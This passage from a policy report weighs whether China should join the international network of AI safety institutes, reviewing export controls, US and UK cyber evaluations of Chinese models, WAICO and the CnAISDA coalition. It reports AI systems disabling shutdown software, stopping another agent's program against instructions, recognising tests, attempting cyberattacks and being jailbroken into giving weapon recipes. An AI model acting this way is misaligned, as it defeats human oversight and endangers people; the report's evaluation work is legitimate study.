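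Not all Chinese testers do so, however. In October 2026 Fangcun AI, a start-up with roots in Tsinghua University, reported that a new DeepSeek model sometimes disabled a shutdown command to keep working. Fangcun is one of only a few independent testers in China, according to Khaleej Times, and its chief executive said DeepSeek did not publicise its own safety work.

The strongest reply is that a seat among testing bodies would add little to China's prestige, since its government already deals directly with the US president on AI. China signed the Bletchley Declaration, and in September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for urgent messages about AI incidents. The members could also make publishing test results a condition of entry, though they would then have to meet the same condition.

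### What the Entity List forbids

American export controls would complicate Chinese membership even if all ten members wanted it. Organisations under US jurisdiction generally need a licence to sell or transfer controlled technology to foreign bodies on the US Commerce Department's Entity List. The government usually justifies a listing by citing ties to foreign military activity.

In March 2025 the US Commerce Department placed restrictions on the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a member of CnAISDA, which China had presented a month earlier. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, so if China joined the network, CAISI's staff would be working with an organisation that their own department had restricted.

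The list does not forbid non-commercial contact, so an American scientist can attend a conference with researchers from the academy or discuss published work with them. But explaining an unpublished way of getting past a model's safeguards might count as a transfer of technology, as might handing over test software. AI Frontiers describes the exact limits as not entirely clear and expects a listing to have a chilling effect. Officials and universities can most easily avoid the risk by staying away from the academy, even where the law would allow a meeting.

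Z.ai is already on the list, and more companies could follow. The Commerce Department has considered adding several other Chinese AI companies, according to Axios's sources as reported by Straight Arrow News. But officials who feared such measures would stifle innovation prevailed.

The Entity List is more a practical obstacle to Chinese membership than an independent reason against it. The US government decides who is on the list and can license particular exchanges. The academy is also only one part of CnAISDA, so American testers could in principle work with other institutions in the coalition.

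### How CAISI tests Chinese models

CAISI already evaluates Chinese models without China's participation, and it presents the results largely as a comparison between the US and China. Its latest assessment, published on 17 September 2026, covers the hacking abilities of GLM-5.3. CAISI described the model as the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks so far. It also estimated that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind the leading US systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

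CAISI and the UK institute made such a comparison in their assessment of Kimi K3, which they first published in July and updated in August. They used two tests. ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker take over the target. The other test, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 machines. An attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

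| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| ExploitBench tasks ending in arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | Not given | 20 of 41 |
| Step reached in The Last Ones, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

The 76% figure comes from Shen (2026), *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*; the others are from the assessment itself. Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best models did so in six and seven. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. UK AISI and CAISI called the results preliminary, partly because Moonshot's hosting setup limited the tests they could run. The simulated network also had no defenders and contained a route left open on purpose.

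Parts of CAISI's work are openly political. Its evaluation of an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, included a "CCP alignment score", which measured how closely the model's answers in four languages matched the Chinese Communist Party's positions. In May 2026 CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier and said the gap was widening. The Decoder suggested that CAISI probably had an agenda, and noted that an independent index showed a fairly steady gap. DeepSeek estimated a lag of three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

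The cyber results are more trustworthy than that history might suggest. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model's hacking abilities were similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. UK AISI reached the same conclusion on its shorter tasks and put the overall lag at four to seven months.

These evaluations mostly reflect China's exclusion. They show that members can learn a lot about Chinese models without Chinese help, which weakens one reason for admitting China, but they do not show that China's presence would do harm. Other members can do the same work. Japan's institute published its own test of GLM-5.3 in October 2026 and found the model more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

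Some American analysts want to make outside testing routine. The 2026 CNAS report *Red Lines* urged the Commerce Department to publish a national security assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese release, according to 虎嗅网's Chinese-language digest, *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守* (2026).

Better measurements may not change many minds in Washington. Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, points out in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations have consistently shown Chinese models behind American ones, yet Americans keep describing China as catching up or about to win. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and none had a clear answer.

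Testing from outside also depends on Chinese companies continuing to release their models. Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced models, according to the House Homeland Security Committee. If it does, CAISI will need Chinese cooperation to examine them, and the United States will lose more by keeping China out than it does now.

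## The case for admitting China

Few people who want China more involved in AI testing ask for its full membership in the network. Adan and colleagues came closest in November 2024. They wanted the network to grow, named China as the most notable frontier developer missing from it, and suggested a limited form of membership. In China Daily the same month, Li and Li argued that China "must not be excluded" from setting global norms for AI, but they were calling for a broader forum under the United Nations.

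More recent writers mostly argue for contact between governments or scientists. In the University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026), Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du say the United States can cooperate on safety without trusting China, sharing its own best models or slowing down. In the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*, Dylan Welch urges both governments to build channels before they need them. The Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said in September 2026 that "no single country or enterprise" could solve the problem alone, according to PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). He too wanted the UN to play the main role.

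Few of these people mention the network, but their reasons apply to it. The most common is that Chinese AI affects everyone, regardless of which countries are members.

### Chinese models reach every member

Chinese companies build models close to the frontier and publish many of them as open weights, so a dangerous ability in one of them can spread to any country. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, writes in *China is scared of AI* (2026) that the models of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot are nearly as powerful as those of Anthropic and OpenAI. He thinks they probably pose many of the same risks, such as helping terrorists carry out cyberattacks or design biological weapons.

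The models are also popular. AP reported in July 2026 that people, especially in the developing world, find Chinese open models appealing and often cheaper than American ones. In the week after its release on 17 October, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the most-used model on OpenRouter, a platform where software developers compare and use models from many companies. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* attributes this ranking to Fangcun AI, a Beijing testing group. OpenRouter is only one platform, so the ranking does not show the model's share of all AI use.

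A developer cannot recall open weights. Users can remove the safeguards, copy the model and run it where nobody can monitor its use. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a British study from July 2026, describes the risk from highly capable models as persistent and irreversible.

For that study, the UK institute gave two Chinese models 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. It also ran them through The Last Ones, the simulated attack on a company network that it later used to test Kimi K3. It then looked for older closed models that had done about as well.

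| Model | Short tasks | The Last Ones | Estimated cost of one full attempt at The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Level with Opus 4.6, released 4 months earlier | Level with Opus 4.5, released almost 7 months earlier | $46 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Level with Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier | Behind Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier | $1.19 |

AISI estimated from these results that leading open-weight models trail the closed frontier by four to seven months on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The estimate fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek's model, which did worse on the network attack than an American model that was behind the frontier. However, DeepSeek's model was far cheaper to run than either Opus model, which cost about $85 for the same attempt.

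The estimate covers only hacking, so it does not show how well the models would help someone make a biological weapon. The institute thinks it slightly underestimated the Chinese models because it did not tune its methods to get the most out of them. It treats the network results as weaker evidence because it had fewer simulated networks than short tasks. The gap could also widen again. In April 2026, two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps the institute had ever measured, and it could not predict whether open models would match them.

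CAISI's estimate for DeepSeek V4 is longer, at about eight months, but it covers overall capability and so does not contradict the British figure. By either estimate, defenders have less than a year to prepare before an openly available model matches today's best closed models.

This is a good reason for the members to study Chinese models, but not necessarily to admit China. The UK institute did all of this work without Chinese help. American officials can also accept that the threat is real and draw the opposite conclusion. Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November 2026 that attackers were using "dangerous" Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He thought the best defence was for American companies to keep their lead.

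Cooperation would help most before a developer publishes a model's weights, while it can still fix a problem or withhold them. Moonshot, for example, released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI issued their assessment between those dates. They concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. But because of the limits of Moonshot's hosting setup, they based their estimate of its overall hacking ability on a single benchmark. With Moonshot's help, they could presumably have run more tests in those eleven days.

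Admitting China would not automatically provide that help. Adan and colleagues advise against arranging pre-deployment access through the network, even for existing members, because the information is too sensitive to share that widely. Foreign testers would still need an agreement with Moonshot.

### Tests agreed without China

If the members settle on testing methods without China, Chinese regulators and companies may ignore them. There would then be two sets of results that nobody could compare. Adan and colleagues expect a wider network to produce more consistent safety standards and less fragmented regulation. Shared procedures would also make it easier for a company to work with evaluators in several countries.

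China already requires companies to register most new public-facing models with the government and put them through a series of tests before release, as Chan explains. Chinese regulation mainly targets political and social risks, such as deepfakes of leaders, answers about Taiwan that the government considers wrong, and chatbots that make users psychologically dependent. A model could pass those tests and still be good at writing malicious software.

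DeepSeek's disagreement with CAISI over how far V4 lags illustrates the problem. To check that it was running the model properly, CAISI used DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The two sides therefore probably disagree because they chose different tests, not because CAISI ran the model incorrectly. If they had agreed on the tests beforehand, they would have had much less to argue about.

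Joint methods would not give the two sides the same priorities, though. Chan warns that Western experts too often assume China shares their fears, when its officials worry less about AI threatening humanity's existence. Their concerns still overlap in part. In China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026), Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University lists AI-assisted cyberattacks, biological risks and losing control of AI agents as risks that China and the United States share. These are close to the risks that the network's members test for, so a common method could start with them.

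Chinese regulators may also be reluctant to require methods that China did not help write. Beijing wants "an equal seat at the AI standards-setting table", according to The Straits Times' *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*. That suggests it would value a say in the methods more than permission to use them, but nobody knows whether it would then apply them at home.

Chinese experts could also improve the tests. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer the same request in Chinese, particularly if the user writes in slang or code words. Researchers in China have built a Chinese-language safety benchmark and used it to find weaknesses in two earlier DeepSeek models. Language alone is a fairly weak reason to admit China, because Singapore is already a member and has many Mandarin speakers. But knowledge of how people in China use and misuse these models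 would be harder to find elsewhere.

### Learning sooner about failures

Testers and security researchers have reported failures in Chinese models. The strongest reports include figures and describe the test, but others are little more than claims in the press.

| Who reported it | Model | What happened | Qualification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fangcun AI | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | It disabled shutdown software in 39% of tests after a warning that shutdown was imminent | The figure fell to 2% when testers told it to allow shutdown |
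| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | It blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than US models did | It may resist manipulation better than other Chinese open-weight models |
| UK AISI and CAISI | Kimi K3 | Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks | The tests took place in simulated settings |
| US security companies | Moonshot's Kimi models | They got online when they should not have, and users could trick them into giving recipes for biological weapons | Press accounts give few details |
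| A security team with roots in California | AI agents linked to Tencent | A "fleet" of them sought information from a map app | Tencent found no deliberate targeting and said it had been evaluating other companies' models |

The last two rows come from Khaleej Times. If Tencent's account is right, the map incident may be weak evidence about Chinese models, since the company could have been testing a foreign one. CAISI also points out that anyone running an open-weight model on their own machines can bypass its safeguards, however well those safeguards perform in a test.

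Fangcun's study is the most informative because a Chinese group examined a Chinese company's model and published the result. Fangcun ran 34 evaluations of whether the model would exceed its instructions, evade human oversight or improperly influence people. In one long task, the model stopped another AI agent's program to free up memory, despite instructions not to interfere. Fangcun also found the model safer than earlier DeepSeek V4 systems in several respects, including its behaviour in blackmail scenarios. But the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested, so its normal behaviour may differ, according to The Straits Times.

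None of these discoveries required China to be a member of the network. DeepSeek gave Fangcun no special access, money or free computing, and Fangcun used the interface available to any paying customer. The network's members could run the same tests.

They are more likely to miss failures that a Chinese company finds internally and keeps to itself. Chinese labs are "scared of revealing things that might hurt their reputation", Chan told AFP in the article Khaleej Times published. Zhang and Du explain that any developer might hesitate, because disclosure makes everyone else safer but leaves the company that discloses worse off and may show attackers a weakness. American companies have nevertheless admitted to several serious incidents in 2026. UK AISI, a government tester, also disclosed that AI agents in one of its own cyber evaluations had taken unsanctioned action against real people and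 organisations.

Private meetings of the network might make it easier for a Chinese institute to admit problems, because it could describe them without making them public. It would hear about other members' failures in return. But the institute could pass on only what companies had told it and the government allowed it to share.

The members would get better early warning from a clear agreement with China on reporting incidents than from admitting it to the network. Sun suggests that the Chinese and US governments identify the responsible departments, decide which incidents require notification, and hold regular discussions between officials and technical experts. This bilateral arrangement would be just as useful to the other members if Washington passed the information on.

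Developers could also help explain test results. Fangcun could measure how much a clear instruction changed the model's response to a shutdown warning, but DeepSeek is much better placed to explain why. It could describe the training behind that behaviour and might be able to check whether it also occurs in ordinary use. A foreign tester can ask DeepSeek without China joining the network, but the company might be more willing to reply if its government officially took part.

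### The promise at Bletchley

The fourth argument is that excluding China is unfair. China agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, whose signatories promised to support an inclusive research network, and ten governments then built a network without China. President Xi Jinping made a broader complaint in Shanghai in July 2026, saying that AI development should be "a symphony of global cooperation" and not a solo performance, AP reported. He also objected to countries "overstretching" national security, which is American politicians' main reason for distrusting Chinese AI.

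This is the weakest of the four arguments for giving China a seat, because the Declaration's wording is loose and most of the other countries at Bletchley have no seat either. Members could honour much of the promise by inviting Chinese scientists to work on common problems. Beijing's preference for the UN would also be a reason to connect the network to UN bodies rather than admit China.

The argument is stronger as a practical point about legitimacy. Adan and colleagues argue that wider participation would make the network more credible and bring in people who notice different safety problems. That credibility matters if the members want governments in Africa or South-East Asia to trust their methods. Many people and companies in those countries may use Chinese models, and Beijing can more easily dismiss a test designed entirely by China's rivals as an attempt to discredit its industry.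 That objection would be harder to make if China had endorsed the method. But its endorsement would help only if the network published embarrassing results for both Chinese and American models.

### Contact or a seat

Most of these benefits require cooperation with particular Chinese scientists or companies. Only a few depend on formal membership.

| Benefit | What members can do now | What contact could add | What a seat could add |
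|---|---|---|---|
| Testing open-weight models | Download and test them | Developers' advice on settings | Little |
| Testing unreleased models | Very little without the developer's permission | Access by agreement with a company | Official encouragement to companies, but no right of access |
| Understanding failures | Test from outside and read published reports | Developers' answers and warnings about incidents | Regular private discussion with a Chinese government-backed body |
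| Chinese-language expertise | Use their own speakers and published benchmarks | Chinese experts to help design and check tests | Little |
| Comparable results | Publish their methods | The same tests run by both sides on the same model | A Chinese say in the network's agreed methods |
| Use of the methods in China | Hope that Chinese testers adopt them | Joint work that makes the methods familiar | Possibly greater willingness by regulators to require them |

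The first steps are therefore possible without admitting China. Zilan Qian of GovAI told AFP that binding agreements between the two governments may be hard to reach in the short term. She expected more progress from researchers who can "compare evaluations and exchange their understanding of AI safety and policy", as Khaleej Times reported. In a modest comparison, a Chinese and a British team could run the same harmless questions on an open-weight model, compare their scores, and work out what caused any differences.

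A seat would last longer than such projects. Individual contacts depend on who holds which job, and either government can stop them during a quarrel. The German Marshall Fund similarly argues that the two countries should start building channels now because they will need them when the risks are harder to ignore. Testers who had met twice a year would already understand each other's methods when an urgent case arose. A political break could still end those meetings, since the members could suspend China or Beijing could walk out.

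The case for full membership depends mainly on whether China would use the network's methods at home. If its regulators required companies to run the agreed tests and publish the results, members would learn things about Chinese models that they cannot easily learn from outside, and unsafe models might never be released. Those benefits would justify considerable effort. But no Chinese regulator has publicly offered to require the tests, and the members have not asked for this as a condition of entry. Without such a commitment, full membership would add fairly little to what working-level contact could achieve.

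## Whether China wants a seat and which body could fill it

China's government has said a lot about how it wants the world to govern AI but very little about the network. Its statements and actions since 2025 suggest that it wants a say in how governments test AI, on equal terms and preferably under the UN. It is less clear which Chinese body could take part, because CnAISDA, the coalition that represents China abroad, does not run the tests.

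### Beijing's stated position

President Xi set out China's position when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. According to *China sends fresh signal on global AI cooperation at WAIC* (Ma and Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, he called for open innovation, AI that is secure and always under human control, mutual learning among civilisations, and better global governance with an important role for the UN. He also wanted countries to align their AI strategies, governance rules and technical standards.

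Xi's complaint about "overstretching" national security came under the second point. In the same sentence, which AP quotes more fully, he opposed "placing one's own security above that of other countries". He was presumably objecting mainly to the American restrictions that keep advanced technology from China, but the complaint would also apply to a refusal to share testing methods on security grounds.

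In September the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called for "true multilateralism" and a global framework built on "broad-based consensus", according to PTI. A group of ten that chose its own members is far from meeting that description. But even if the UN has the main role, other groups can still contribute. For example, prominent Chinese scientists helped oversee the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on AI risks that began as a British project. Singer and colleagues list that report among the steps that brought Chinese experts into international work on frontier AI.

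The UN does not yet offer what the network does. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, lists the UN's recent work on AI: General Assembly resolutions, a scientific panel, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance that first met in July 2026. He thinks the UN is doing little of substance on AI. A panel can review test results, but it cannot replace government laboratories running the same test on the same model.

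The best evidence that China might accept both channels is a document CnAISDA presented at its launch in Paris in February 2025. The document, which Singer and colleagues reprint in part, proposes the UN as the "central platform for governance consultations", with AI safety institutes around the world leading discussion of common risks and sharing best practices. It also calls for international research networks, exchanges of technical tools, and help for developing countries with safety-testing platforms. Most of this would fit within the network's mission statement.

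However, CnAISDA is not the Chinese government, and the document is now old. Since then, the US government has described its part in the network as a way to counter authoritarian influence, which must have made membership less attractive to Beijing.

The document contains no request for a seat either. Neither Singer and colleagues nor AI Frontiers reports a Chinese request to join, although both describe CnAISDA's international ambitions in detail. The same people wrote both accounts, so they count as one piece of evidence. The nearest thing to a request is the way CnAISDA's supporters describe it. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs and CnAISDA's main public spokesperson, presented it in Paris as the equivalent of other countries' institutes. DigiChina found that the official list of side events at the Paris summit also called it "the Chinese equivalent of the AI Safety Institute".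 This looks like an attempt to show that China is eligible without risking a refusal.

### WAICO and the network

Much of China's recent effort in AI diplomacy has gone into a body of its own, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang announced the government's support for creating it in July 2025. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026 in Shanghai, where WAICO has its headquarters. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony.

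The signatories included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records that eight more governments, including Iran, Tanzania and Vietnam, signed on 30 and 31 July. By 12 August, the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, was speaking of 38 founding members, none of which belongs to the G7 or the EU.

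WAICO has no announced plan to test AI models. Magliveras summarises the six functions in Article 3 of the agreement:

- matching supply and demand for AI among the members;
- helping countries build their capacity to use AI;
- aligning development strategies, governance rules and technical standards, and sharing best practices;
- cooperating on science and technology, including open-source AI;
- promoting global governance in step with the UN;
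- working with other international organisations.

The agreement covers only civilian AI. Anna Sytnik (2026) points out in *Интеллектуальное большинство*, an article for the Russian newspaper Kommersant, that the agreement creates no permanent independent body for scientific and technical review, even though WAICO aims to help align technical standards. WAICO's council can set up subsidiary bodies, so the members could add a testing group later.

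| | The network | WAICO |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Nine countries and the EU | 38 founding members by August 2026 |
| Founding text | A mission statement without binding duties | A treaty that takes effect after three ratifications |
| Joining | No published procedure | Open to all states, with the council's approval |
| Decisions | No published voting rule | Consensus if possible, otherwise two-thirds of members voting |
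| Model testing | Joint exercises and shared guidance | Not among its listed functions |
| China's position | Outside | Host, and first to ratify |

La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro* reports that China ratified the WAICO agreement early. This shows how much Beijing cares about the organization. The Russian government has also accepted the agreement. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026) says the agreement takes effect on 26 November 2026, but it gives the same date for Russia's decree, so the two dates may have been mixed up.

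A country can belong to both WAICO and the network. Magliveras names Kenya, a founding member of the network, among WAICO's original signatories, and Sytnik reports that Singapore, another network member, is considering an invitation to join WAICO. WAICO's agreement doesn't bar China from working with the network, and the sixth function seems to encourage such contact.

American pressure could still force countries to choose between American and Chinese groups. In June 2026 Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, a US-led group for cooperation on AI supply chains, and then became a founder of WAICO. Sytnik writes that Washington has since drafted a warning that countries joining the rival Chinese system could lose their place in Pax Silica. American officials could make the same argument to Kenya or Singapore, although the draft does not concern the network.

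Sytnik calls WAICO an answer to Western arrangements that work as closed clubs and put pressure on China. George Chen of the Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, told AP that it could be seen as a reply to Pax Silica. If they are right, Beijing may now have less interest in a junior place among the ten. China hosts WAICO and is its leading AI power, and no American official can block China's proposals there.

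WAICO competes with the network mainly over standards. If WAICO's members adopted their own methods for testing models, dozens of governments might use those instead of the network's, and China would have less reason to care what the network's ten members agree on. But neither the United States nor Britain has joined WAICO, so it cannot replace the network as a place to work with their testers, and China would still have a reason to want that contact.

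### CnAISDA as China's representative

CnAISDA held its launch event on 11 February 2025, alongside the Paris AI Action Summit. Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance hosted it with the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute. DigiChina found eight member institutions on the coalition's website:

- the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence;
- the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT);
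- the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID);
- the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences;
- Peking University;
- the Shanghai AI Laboratory;
- the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute;
- Tsinghua University.

Tsinghua is the centre of the coalition and provides its address and telephone number. CCID is an unusual member because it belongs to the industry ministry and had played little part in international discussions of AI policy. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may handle coordination, or represent industrial development to balance the members concerned about safety. CCID also works with the military industry, including on testing services, which would give American security officials another reason to distrust the coalition.

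Besides Fu, the eminent people involved include Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, and Xue Lan, a policy scholar who advises China's cabinet, the State Council. The website also features Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Wei Kai of CAICT, so the institutions that run tests are represented.

The government backs CnAISDA, but the exact relationship is unclear. Fu wrote that the founders established it "with government support", and AI Frontiers reports that an official from the National Development and Reform Commission, the powerful state planning agency, later confirmed this publicly. This support does not make CnAISDA a government office, and Singer and colleagues could not identify which ministry, if any, supervises it.

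CnAISDA also had few resources in 2025. In June, Singer and colleagues found no sign of dedicated staff, research teams or a budget, whereas the UK institute started with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. AI Frontiers reported the same gaps that October, and CnAISDA's website still had no Chinese version, which suggests that its founders were addressing foreigners. Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit* described CnAISDA as "not even a concrete organization" but a loose network without a secretariat. It may have hired staff since then, but the published evidence does not show this.

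At the World AI Conference in July 2025, CnAISDA reissued the voluntary safety commitments that 17 Chinese companies had signed the previous December, adding slightly more on international cooperation and frontier risks. CnAISDA can evidently bring companies together, but it could not get DeepSeek, China's best-known developer, to sign the new version, although DeepSeek had signed the first.

### How CnAISDA compares with the French and Canadian institutes

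Being a coalition would not disqualify CnAISDA, since France and Canada, both members of the network, also spread their institutes' work across existing organisations. Singer and colleagues say CnAISDA followed this newer approach rather than creating a new government body, as Britain and the United States did.

CnAISDA's stated mandate is closer to the network's original purpose than that of France's institute. Its Paris document calls for early-warning thresholds for AI systems that could cause catastrophic or existential harm. France had announced its institute a month earlier without discussing whether people might struggle to control advanced AI.

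The French and Canadian institutes are ahead of CnAISDA in other ways. Their governments have clearly given them the job, so other members know whom they are dealing with. France and Canada have also done practical work on testing or its methods, whereas in 2025 CnAISDA had no testing programme to bring to a joint exercise.

| | CnAISDA | French and Canadian institutes |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | Coalition of eight existing institutions | Existing organisations under one mandate |
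| Relationship to government | Backed by the government, but no ministry publicly in charge | Named by their governments as national institutes |
| Main role | Representing China abroad and advising the government | National work on AI risks, and membership of the network |
| Testing | None of its own in 2025; some member institutions test models | France had an evaluation programme by 2024; Canada has helped with the network's work on methods |

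Staffing matters less for a coalition than for a body like the UK institute, because member institutions can lend it people. But someone still has to decide which tests to run, keep other members' information confidential and answer when a result looks wrong, which would be difficult without a secretariat.

### Who tests models in China

The coalition's strongest tester is probably the Shanghai AI Laboratory. In July 2025, it and Concordia AI published a framework for frontier risks, along with test results for both Chinese and foreign models.

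Until then, Chinese testers had done little work on strategic deception by AI systems or on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Even after that study, AI Frontiers described Chinese work on evaluations and safeguards as far less mature than American and British work.

The laboratory also maintains tools that other testers can use. Its OpenCompass platform includes third-party tests of whether a model answers truthfully and whether hostile inputs can mislead it. A separate test set, FLAMES, checks whether a model's answers match human values. But IAPS notes that the laboratory's main job is to support the Chinese AI industry, so other members might worry that it would use what it learned to improve Chinese models.

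CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, has closer ties to companies and the government. It helps lead the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, the trade body that produced the 17 companies' commitments. Its Fangsheng platform mostly tests content, but CAICT has also shown interest in less conventional risks. A report on the platform prominently cited the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's fear that AI could take over from humanity, and another CAICT paper discusses AI-assisted cyberattacks and the loss of human control. Singer and colleagues caution that it is sometimes unclear how good the coalition members' testing is.

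The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence also evaluates models. It has already worked with Singapore, a member of the network, on red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. A Chinese institution can therefore do practical safety work with a member even though China has no seat. Similar work with Americans would be difficult, however, because the academy is on the US Entity List.

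The industry ministry has also started a testing project outside CnAISDA. On 13 July 2026 its National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre invited companies and experts to help build a safety benchmark for generative AI. Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, reports that the benchmark will examine content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. Within these six qualities it will cover 31 risks in five categories.

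The centre plans to combine human oversight with stress testing and automated fuzzing, in which a program feeds a model many unexpected inputs to make it fail. It aims to reduce false answers, data leaks and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. The network's members also study jailbreaks, but none of the six headings is about cyberattacks, weapons or loss of control. Some of those dangers may be among the 31 risks. In July the project was still recruiting partners and was not yet a working test.

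On 14 September 2026 the Chinese authorities released version 3.0 of their AI Safety Governance Framework. It updates the official classification of AI risks and makes recommendations on technical safeguards and governance, according to PTI. A shared list of risks would help Chinese institutions decide what to test. But testers also need questions to ask, a way to score the answers and a threshold for delaying a release, which a classification does not provide.

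These projects suggest that China has enough technical skill to take part in joint testing, but the work is still scattered, as it was in 2024. CnAISDA gave foreigners a single point of contact without putting anyone in charge of Chinese testing.

### One word for safety and security

Translation would also be a problem with any Chinese participant, because the word 安全 (*ānquán*) means both safety and security. It appears in the Chinese terms for AI safety, cybersecurity and national security, and an English translator has to decide which meaning the writer intended.

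In one proposal in CnAISDA's Paris document, the English text asks governments to improve AI "safety", then calls for international AI "security research networks". The Chinese text uses 安全, which can mean either word, both times. An English reader could take the second phrase to mean research on protecting computer systems from attack, when the intended meaning may have been research on making AI safe.

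The coalition's English name, the China AI Safety and Development Association, also differs from its Chinese name, which puts development first and calls the group a network. Singer and colleagues suspect that the English version stresses safety for a foreign audience, and that "association" may help avoid confusion with the International Network. The Chinese order also fits domestic politics, because balancing development with 安全 (safety or security) is one of Xi's central themes.

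Chinese institutions add to the difficulty by giving the word their own meanings. CAICT published a framework for AI 安全 in 2018, before most governments had heard of AI safety as a field. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require companies to assess the 安全 of their services, mainly to stop politically sensitive content. If a Chinese report says a model has passed its safety tests, it could therefore mean that the model refuses to help build weapons, that the model avoids criticising the Communist Party, or both.

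The UK also made the distinction between safety and security harder to follow when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The institute's Chinese name does not need to change, because Chinese uses the same word for both.

Testers can avoid much of this confusion by naming the specific danger. "How often does the model finish a simulated cyberattack?" translates far better than "Is the model safe?" The network already asks for this precision in its guidance on automated tests. Chinese and British teams that followed it could run the same cyber test even if they disagreed about political content.

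### Which body could take part

Several Chinese institutions could do part of the job, but each has an obvious drawback.

| Institution | What it could contribute | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| CnAISDA | A recognised, government-backed contact for foreign institutes | No staff, budget or tests of its own in 2025 |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Experience of testing for frontier risks | Supports the Chinese AI industry |
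| CAICT | A testing platform and close ties to companies | Part of a ministry; its platform mostly tests content |
| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | Evaluations and experience of working with Singapore | On the US Entity List |
| National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre | A planned benchmark covering 31 risks | Had only begun recruiting partners in July 2026; outside CnAISDA |
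| Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance | Tests of Chinese models and past contact with the UK institute | Works for the city of Beijing; outside CnAISDA |

It would probably work best for CnAISDA to hold the seat and the Shanghai AI Laboratory to run the tests. CnAISDA already claims to represent China, so Beijing would not have to favour one institution openly. The laboratory has the most relevant experience and has used the UK institute's Inspect software, which would make results easier to compare. CnAISDA would first need at least a small secretariat and a written mandate from the government. The other members would need to know who was responsible for protecting their information and whether the Chinese side could report a bad result about a Chinese model.

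CAICT would be the better choice if the members mainly wanted to influence Chinese companies. But even CAICT could not promise that China would require the network's tests, because much of that power belongs to the Cyberspace Administration of China, which is not part of CnAISDA. CnAISDA or one of its members could fill a seat fairly soon, but the commitment that would make Chinese membership most valuable would have to come from a regulator outside the coalition.

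## What joint testing would reveal to a Chinese participant

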